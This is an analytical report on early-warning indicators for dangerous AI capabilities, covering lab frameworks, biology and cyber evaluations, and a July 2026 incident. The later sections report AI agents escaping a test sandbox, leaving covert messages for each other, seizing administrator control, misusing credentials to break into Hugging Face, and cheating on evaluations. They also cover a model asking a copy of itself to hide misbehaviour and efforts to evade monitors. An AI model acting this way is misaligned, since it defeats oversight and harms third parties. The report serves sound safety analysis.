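In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months.

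| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | First model treated as High | Added safeguards against misuse, then strengthened them with each launch |
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" that a new model, Astra, is Critical | Tightened security, paused Astra work that didn't meet the new standard, and extended monitoring |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Judged the safeguards good enough for release, with advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group |

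OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in August the company reached its conclusion the night before publication, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It acted without waiting for proof that Astra was Critical, which took another 25 days. Acting when a company can't rule out a danger is a good rule, because anyone who wants to continue must then produce evidence that rules it out.

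The further testing gave much stronger grounds for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that evaluators worried the model had seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

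However, Astra already had these abilities when the August warning came. The warning left time to prepare safeguards for release but not for development, and safeguards during development are what the Critical level adds to High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring had not covered every training run or use of models with tools. Eleven days after the warning, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, so OpenAI needed more preparation time than it had.

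OpenAI could have used the High rating as its alert level for Critical. That rating came six months earlier, and OpenAI had foreseen even that in 2025, when its models' scores on hacking puzzles were rising fast. In biology, OpenAI announced additional safeguards and testing in June 2025, as its models approached High. Starting work in February on the development safeguards for Critical would have followed the same principle.

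Lower alert levels can be useful even if they require no safeguards. OpenAI's original framework had Low and Medium levels, which the company dropped in 2025 when it simplified the system. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, criticises that revision mainly for removing persuasion from the tracked risks, but its argument that a company must track risks long before they become problems also applies to the lower levels.

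OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It is hard to say how much of the company's slowdown the threshold caused, because OpenAI attributed it to the attack on Hugging Face as well as to Astra's results. It might have taken many of the same steps after the attack even without a framework.

The monitoring system that OpenAI introduced that summer contains a clearer if-then commitment than the framework, because it sets the condition, deadline and default response in advance. If the monitors detect a probable breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

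OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached Critical. The post announcing the rating also said that OpenAI's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though other safeguards might have caught it. Whether that is good enough depends on how many attackers try, how often they can retry and what each success could lead to. The framework sets no numerical limit to compare the result with.

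By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework because models were reaching levels that were mostly hypothetical in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old ratings were still in use on 5 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, to vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Later that month OpenAI wrote that it now used safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI has changed important parts of its process, but it isn't clear that it has finished the new framework.

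### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports.

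Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. Its competitors would continue, the least careful of them would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its influence and its ability to study the best models. OpenAI has a similar exception, which lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

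Critics of such exceptions reply that every company can use the others as an excuse. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure their risk against competitors, standards can fall across the industry. Suppose three companies each promise to pause only if they have a clear lead. At most one can have a clear lead, and in a close race none does, so none would have to pause when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Companies also rarely explain why they changed a policy, so outsiders struggle to tell a sensible correction from a weaker commitment.

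The critics are right about what the promise is now worth, but its removal didn't end pauses. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models.

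The waiting period is more useful as a commitment than the training delay, because it starts automatically and has a fixed length. It will help most if Anthropic can finish the relevant safety tests in 14 days. The training delay shows that Anthropic is willing to slow down, at least when its leaders choose to. However, outsiders could not have predicted the delay from a published threshold, or insisted on it if Anthropic had decided against it.

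Common thresholds would make it harder for a developer to justify continuing on the grounds that its competitors are. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a series of capability levels, with developers required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. In it, OpenAI complained that it had paused training in September, to its real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. To pass the first level, a developer would have to show that people can reliably monitor the model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that month by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

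OpenAI would use several tests of capability, but mainly perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is a good indicator in some ways, since it tends to improve smoothly and evaluators can measure it on every new model. But it isn't tied to any particular route to catastrophe, so a better score wouldn't show whether a model can help with a biological weapon, for example. Developers would still need alert levels for each route. The proposal would also work only if other companies accepted it and somebody checked their measurements.

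### Warning people outside the company

A company's safeguards cover only its own models. If Astra can break into a well-protected browser, other developers' models will probably be able to soon, and hospitals and power companies need time to strengthen their defences.

The alert-level formula applies to them too, and those who need longest to prepare should be warned first. Suppose infrastructure operators need twelve months to prepare and the developer needs six. With two months between tests and a four-month doubling time, the operators should be warned when models reach 2.8 hours, well before the developer's own alarm at 8 hours.

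Current practice is closer to the reverse. Under its framework, Google aims to share information with governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. By then, the model has passed the danger threshold and the safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI warned the US government earlier. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official who said the company had volunteered its plans to delay Astra. That was useful, but a voluntary warning depends on the company's goodwill.

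*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a regular channel for such warnings, modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. Researchers privately tell the software's maintainers about a flaw so that a fix is ready before criminals learn of it. OpenAI did this with the results from GPT-6 Cyber, reporting 304 critical findings in the Linux operating system to its maintainers, along with proposed repairs, according to CNA.

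O'Brien and colleagues want a similar system for dangerous abilities. Developers, evaluators and others who discover that a model has one would tell a government coordinator, who would pass the report to the agencies best placed to respond. This is harder than reporting a flaw, because there may be no obvious fix and nobody responsible for making one. If a model can help novices grow a dangerous virus, the coordinator might have to alert health officials, laboratories and the companies that sell DNA. But sharing the report more widely also makes it more likely to reach someone who would misuse it.

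Companies may also stay quiet, so governments need other ways to find out. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that makes a company's research ten times faster and is learning to deceive its overseers. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends regular government interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, and inspectors based inside companies. It also recommends that the government decide in advance what would activate its emergency plans, and practise those plans in drills. Without that preparation, officials who receive a warning might spend the time they have to respond deciding who is in charge.

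The EU has a formal way to report AI risks that doesn't rely on companies to report them. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons. The European Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. Article 90 doesn't require the panel to publish its alerts, and it isn't clear whether the panel has ever issued one.

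## Testing whether the indicators give warning

Anyone who receives an alert, such as a company's safety team or an EU office, has to decide how far to trust the indicator behind it. They could compare the indicator's past warnings with what happened next, but for catastrophic AI risk there are few past warnings and no catastrophes, so most of the evidence covers only some of the steps between a test score and a harm.

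### What a fair test requires

Suppose a team predicts that once a model scores 50% on a certain hacking test, some model will reach the danger threshold within a year. This prediction can be shown to be wrong because the team fixed the score, the event and the deadline in advance. If the team had only called 50% "a warning sign", it could count almost any later event as a success. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about early warnings of abrupt climate changes, arguing that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that has no timescale.

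A team should test whether an indicator predicts that a model will reach the danger threshold, not whether it predicts a catastrophe. If a warning works, people add safeguards that prevent the catastrophe, so a team that counted only catastrophes would record its best warnings as false alarms. The team also needs a separate way to establish whether a model has reached the threshold, and that method has to be more thorough than the indicator.

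A fair test also measures lead time, because an indicator can identify dangerous models perfectly but too late. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show this with a small, harmless failure in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself. They collected responses to 3,630 prompts from each of three small models and marked where each loop began. They set each monitor to raise an alarm on at most 5% of normal responses. A stuck model keeps going until it reaches the length limit, so checking only whether a response has reached that limit identifies these failures almost perfectly, but only after they have ended.

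De Negri and colleagues also tried monitors that read a model's internal activity. Some that scored equally well on the usual measure of accuracy differed greatly in how early they raised an alarm. On two of the models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the loop began, but on the third it came after the loop had begun. Reports of criminals using AI also come too late, after the misuse has begun.

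Finally, a fair test includes models that never reached the threshold. An indicator that goes off for every new model will catch every dangerous one, so it will look perfect if the team checks only the dangerous models. The team therefore has to keep results for the other models too and count the false alarms.

### False alarms and small samples

Even a fairly accurate indicator gives mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 2 of 40 new models cross a danger threshold, and that the indicator catches 90% of the models that cross it and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. On average it will give

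2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct alarms and 38 × 0.1 = 3.8 false ones.

Only 1.8 of the 5.6 alarms, or about a third, are right. If 10 of the 40 models crossed the threshold, 75% of the same indicator's alarms would be right. So to judge an alarm, a developer needs to know both the indicator's accuracy and roughly how many models are dangerous.

Alarms that are right a third of the time may be good enough, depending on the response to them. If each alarm leads to two weeks of extra testing, developers do six weeks of testing for each dangerous model they find, which is a small burden. If each alarm stops a training run for months, people will soon look for reasons to ignore the alarms. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that false alarms damage credibility as well as wasting money, and that people with different costs and deadlines need different warning levels.

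A developer can reduce false alarms by following each alarm with a second test. If the second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm 1.62 of the 1.8 correct alarms and only 0.38 of the 3.8 false ones, so 81% of the confirmed alarms will be correct. However, the two tests together catch only 81% of the dangerous models, compared with 90% for the first test alone. If both tests fail for the same reason, for example because the model detects that it is being tested and underperforms, the second test adds very little.

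A team would have to estimate an indicator's error rates from very few cases. Suppose, for illustration, that an indicator has caught all five of the models that have crossed the threshold so far. An indicator that misses 45% of dangerous models would still catch five in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so this record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 45%. To show that the miss rate is below 10% at the same confidence level, the team would need 29 catches in a row. It is unlikely to get that many, and several of the models would probably be closely related, so they would provide less evidence than 29 separate cases.

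### High scores and laboratory work

Biology has the most evidence on whether an indicator measures the ability that matters. The usual indicator has been a written test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virology experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to a post by a METR researcher (METR, 2026).

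Models have since scored well above the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with a new AI model called Beam, gives results for a related test on human pathogens. A score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields, and every model in the comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%. All of them would therefore have passed a warning threshold set at the level of a human expert, so that threshold no longer helps distinguish one model from another. The report also notes that the Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

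Researchers have tried to close this gap by testing people who use AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews the early attempts. In a 2023 test, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used language models to help plan a biological attack. There was no comparison group. In a later RAND study, 45 people worked in teams that had either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with a language model didn't produce significantly better plans.

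A 2024 OpenAI study with "early warning system" in its title belongs with these early attempts. It too tested what people could find out and write down rather than what they could do in a laboratory, where a good written plan can still fail. The study was a reasonable first step, but its results don't show what current models can do.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested laboratory work directly. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters for dangerous topics were switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They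 got safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

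This is good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't show that AI was useless. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had really doubled a novice's odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Some of the smaller measures favoured AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

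The trial is especially useful because participants could use o3, the model that beat most virologists on a written test. It gave these novices at most modest help in the laboratory. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model.

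The virology test raised an alarm in early 2025, but a thorough trial that summer didn't find the danger. The alarm may have been false, or it may have been true but early, with practical help following once models or their users improved. Nobody can tell which, because nobody set a deadline for the danger to appear when the alarm was raised.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, even for the time of the trial. They tested novices rather than trained biologists, supplied all the equipment and materials, and simplified some of the tasks. They also point out that people may get better at using AI, and that newer tools make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. A threat modeller can use the trial to show that a high test score doesn't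 imply practical help, but not to conclude that today's models provide little help.

### Rare behaviour in wide use

Similarly, a test of a few thousand requests can miss a very rare dangerous response that will happen often once the model answers billions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They send a request many times to estimate the probability that it produces a dangerous answer, rather than just recording whether it produced one. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest grow in a regular way with the number of requests, so researchers can predict how large they will be in a much bigger sample.

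Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it does so again with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. The team can therefore forecast dangerous answers before seeing any. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in each test set.

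The method was tested on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 requests were used to predict 90,000. Some of the misses were much larger, so the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Predictions that are too low are the more dangerous mistake, and they occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

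Jones and colleagues also predicted how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself, depending on the instructions a developer gave it. Their average error was five percentage points. In these tests the model picked one of two written answers, so the results may be weak evidence of what an agent would do with real access to a company's computers.

The method assumes that people will use the model as the testers did. Attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. Jones and colleagues didn't test either case, and their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, still far short of real use. Within those limits, theirs is one of the few indicators with a published error rate. It suits ordinary misuse much better than loss of control, where the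 worry is that tests and real use will differ.

### From an ability to a harm

Even a perfect measure of an ability does not show how much harm the ability would cause. In the largest survey on this question, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

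Nobody can check this prediction in any useful amount of time. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.985¹⁰, or 86%. If it is 0.3%, the chance is 97%. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and it would take about 200 such years to rule out 1.5% at 95% confidence.

Forecasters may not hold to the 1.5% once the condition comes true. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results of the wet-lab trial came out. By then o3 had matched the virologists, but the median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. They were a different group answering a slightly different question, and some may not have known about o3. But the result suggests that people may not raise their estimates when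 an indicator moves, even if others said in a survey that they should.

The respondents also disagreed widely, which the median of 0.3% doesn't show. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to predict the result of the trial itself, which could be checked. The median respondent expected 12% of the people without AI to finish all three tasks, and 27% of those with it. The true figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists did worst, with median predictions of 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The skilled forecasters did best, at 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, but when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the order of the groups stayed the same more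 than 75% of the time.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. This gives threat modellers an agreed way to interpret a future result, but the agreement is based on opinion, since no one has seen how outbreaks respond to changes in novices' skills.

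### Whether the warning comes in time

The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked its participants when AI would match the top virologists. Most expected this after 2030, but o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A company that scheduled its biological safeguards by these forecasts would have introduced them at least five years late.

The forecasts in the two surveys were wrong in opposite directions. Respondents in one expected the test score to rise much later than it did, while a largely similar mix of experts and forecasters in the other expected AI to help in the laboratory much more than it did. A team therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that everything will happen sooner. It might reasonably assume that test scores will rise faster than experts say, but remain unsure how soon practical help will follow.

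Forecasts based on measured trends have also underestimated the speed of progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the February estimate is for an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

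A fourfold increase would take 16 months on the November estimate but only a little over nine on the February estimate, and the newer models may have shortened that again. A developer that had used the November figure to set an alert level would have lost nearly half its preparation time within three months, even though nothing was wrong with the test.

AISI doesn't claim that the new models represent a new, faster trend, which is sensible with only two of them. It deserves credit for publishing figures that later results could contradict. However, it made the February estimate internally and described it publicly only after the newer models had overtaken it, so outsiders couldn't properly check it as a forecast.

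The most complete attempt to test a warning used much smaller models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a model would acquire induction during training. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence the way it continued before. It tends to appear suddenly, but a simpler part of the model, which attends to the previous token, usually forms first. Howe used the growth of this part as the warning.

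Howe trained 45 tiny models on an artificial language. Fifteen of them couldn't learn the ability, because Howe had either removed all the repetition from their training data or built them with one layer instead of two. The alarm didn't go off in any of those 15. In the other 30, it went off a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training. Tracking the model's overall error in predicting text would have ranked the 30 models equally well, but with a median warning of only 50 steps.

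Howe then committed to the rule in writing before testing it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten cases in the first trial, which used larger models, and in nine of ten in the second, which used a different language.

Howe also tried to cause false alarms by using a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons. The alarm then went off in all ten models that could never acquire the ability. Without this test, the rule would have looked flawless. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour at the same time as the internal one removed all ten false alarms.

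Howe reports that the improved alarm gave no false alarms in 33 models that couldn't learn the ability. A sample this small still allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and the 33 models came from several different set-ups. Howe works alone and kept the advance predictions in a public code repository, not with an independent registry, so it would help if someone else repeated the work.

Scale is a bigger limitation. Howe trained models with at most two layers and ran the whole project on one consumer graphics card. Howe also checked public models of up to about a billion parameters, but those checks could show only that the internal sign came before the ability, not how well it predicted when the ability would appear. Howe explicitly doesn't claim that the method works for frontier models.

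Several things would have to change before this kind of alarm could work on frontier models. Researchers know which internal component forms before a model learns induction, but they don't know the equivalent for most dangerous abilities. Frontier developers also train one expensive model at a time, so they can't train 45 copies to measure an alarm's false-positive rate. Nor can they easily train comparison models that are unable to learn the ability. In related experiments, Howe found that the alarm with the fewest false positives failed worst when the training method changed, and developers change their methods with almost every model.

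The length of the warning matters too. Across 80 of Howe's models, the alarm went off about 84% of the way from the start of training to the appearance of the ability. If that held for a frontier model that acquired a dangerous ability on day 100 of training, the developer would have 16 days' notice. That is enough time to pause the run and test the model, but not to build safeguards that take six months.

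| Evidence | Forecast fixed in advance? | Lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute on the virology test | Yes | None, since AI got there about five years early | Not measured |
| Parry and colleagues on the wet-lab trial | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
| AISI on cyber tasks | Partly | Not measured | Not measured |
| Jones and colleagues on rare answers | Yes | Measured in requests, up to 1,000 times the test | Not measured, but 34% of forecasts of the riskiest request were too low |
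| De Negri and colleagues on repetition | Yes | 137 to 232 tokens on two models, none on the third | Set at 5% |
| Howe on induction | Yes | About 15% of training | None in 33 models |

Only the last two studies measured both lead time and false alarms, which was possible because the failures they studied are harmless and easy to produce thousands of times. Nobody has measured both for an indicator of catastrophic risk.

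### Validation without outcomes

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop on AI risk modelling where experts regarded validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can check a flood risk model against records of past floods, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes, and the models are built to prevent the events that would supply them. Near misses might stand in for catastrophes, but Jackson and colleagues note that they are poorly documented. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to a natural test.

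The participants didn't agree on what standard of validation would be good enough. They thought a risk model should help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, a lower standard than predicting the future correctly. That is fair, but it makes it harder to tell when a risk model has failed. They suggested several partial remedies.

In a sensitivity analysis, the team changes one uncertain number at a time and sees how much the result moves. The bank thief in the earlier example had a 1% chance of success against any one customer. If the team varies the chance of writing a convincing email from 70% to 90%, around the original estimate of 80%, the result ranges only from about 0.9% to 1.1%. Varying the chance of getting the one-time code from 5% to 40% moves the result from 0.5% to 4%, so the team should spend its money on better evidence about the chance of getting the code.

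Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the most important numbers keep the same ranking when different experts supply them. A risk model that passes both checks is at least consistent, but it may still be wrong because neither check can reveal a step the team left out.

Participants also favoured building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Agreement between the models is reassuring if they are independent, but they may share a mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the biologists and the tournament forecasters both wrongly expected AI to take until about 2030 to match the virologists.

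The most convincing remedy is to test single steps of a route by experiment. For example, a risk model might have used the median forecast that a novice with AI had a 27% chance of completing the laboratory work. The wet-lab trial would have revealed that this estimate was about five times too high for the AI models of mid-2025. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the result of such a trial with the risk model's estimate before updating the model, so that the team learns how far off the estimate was.

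Such trials are slow. METR's post points out that developers released four new frontier models while the wet-lab trial was running, and that a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The post therefore proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the quick tests used in between correctly. That works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a release, which it can't do for a model that anyone can download.

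The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. According to the post, skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money. Trials of whether AI helps experts design new weapons would be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define safely. As a result, the steps that matter most for the worst outcomes may be tested last.

In the meantime, a team can list the assumptions behind each number in its risk model, along with the evidence for each assumption and the team's confidence in it. Participants in the workshop thought this more achievable than full validation. One entry might be the assumption that AI gives novices little help with virus work, based on a single trial with models from the summer of 2025. The team should also record what would overturn the assumption, such as a new trial with a larger effect or an AI tool that assembles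 DNA sequences without errors. If several generations of models come out and nobody repeats the trial, the team should mark the assumption as unsupported and stop using it to argue that a model is safe.

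## What was visible before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face was a real-world test of early warning. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The AI agents being tested got out of that environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems without being asked to.

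The attack did far less harm than a catastrophe would, but it had precursors going back to April. An event discovered in August could not have served as a warning in July, so when an event was discovered matters as much as when it happened.

### Who knew what before 11 July

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's incident report of 26 August, which describes how agents misused an internal service for downloading software, first to leave each other messages and later to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) covers a different model, which OpenAI built to work alone for long periods. The finding on cheating comes from a post by METR (2026) about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that later took part in the attack.

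| Date in 2026 | Event | When the company learned | When the public learned | Known before 11 July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | OpenAI's agents write their first file to the download service | By 26 August | By 26 August | Not publicly |
| From April | Anthropic's models commit breaches during tests | By 30 July | 30 July | Not publicly |
| May | Google's Gemini models commit breaches during a test | By September | September | Not publicly |
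| 12 May | An OpenAI agent leaves the first message for other agents | Around 26 May | August | Inside OpenAI |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and use other people's credentials on Hugging Face | Around the same time, at least in part | By 26 August | Inside OpenAI |
| June or earlier | OpenAI's long-running model posts to public GitHub against instructions | Soon afterwards | 20 July | Inside OpenAI |
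| 18 June | OpenAI's agents access a Medicare portal | August | August or later | No |
| 26 June | METR reports a record rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | By 26 June | 26 June | Publicly |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of the download service | Alert on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | By 26 August | Inside OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | 19 July or later | From 21 July | No |

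The breaches by Anthropic's and Google's models would have interested OpenAI, because they too happened during tests. But a precursor at one company is a warning to the others only if somebody tells them about it in time.

Outsiders haven't checked the most important rows. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the agreed period started on 26 June, but that virtually everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The account of May and June is therefore OpenAI's own. It is fairly believable, since it makes the company look bad, but it may leave things out.

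### What outsiders could see

On 10 July, almost the only warning sign visible to outsiders was evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the cheating in the model's documentation. METR found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid attacks in its draft answers to find out how its final answer would be tested.

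The model cheated so much that METR couldn't measure its time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR nevertheless called the cheating "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment. The model misbehaved openly, and OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents from its internal use, so METR thought the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehavior.

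METR had private information about earlier incidents, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal misbehaviour, and was still somewhat reassured. This is strong evidence against the idea that anyone could have seen the attack coming.

METR's argument had a gap, because good monitoring in one part of a company is weak evidence about monitoring in another. METR praised OpenAI's monitoring of internal deployments, but the attack began in a test, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company wasn't running its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those tests.

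An experiment in METR's June progress report has a similar gap. METR (2026) had a researcher play an AI model trying to get past monitors. The researcher fooled them with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that fooling monitors would be very hard for current models. The July agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, so METR may have been right about monitors that read an agent's reasoning, but the July test had no such monitors.

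METR had also tested the less important of the two models involved in the attack. The other model carried out most of the attack. It was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had never meant to release, and the public knew nothing about how it behaved.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had much better warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others.

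Around 26 May, 46 days before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, 14 days before the breach, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test that later produced the attack, and they found the message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

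The download service crashed on 4 July, overloaded by the agents' activity. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the flaw, removed a shared credential and notified the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

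OpenAI had treated the agents' behaviour as a software flaw. This would have been reasonable for a human intruder who had found one hole, but these agents kept looking for another. A team had noticed the message board in May and the staff on call had found it in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response either didn't know about it or didn't see why it mattered. A threat modeller with an overview of all the routes might have connected the board to the agents' behaviour.

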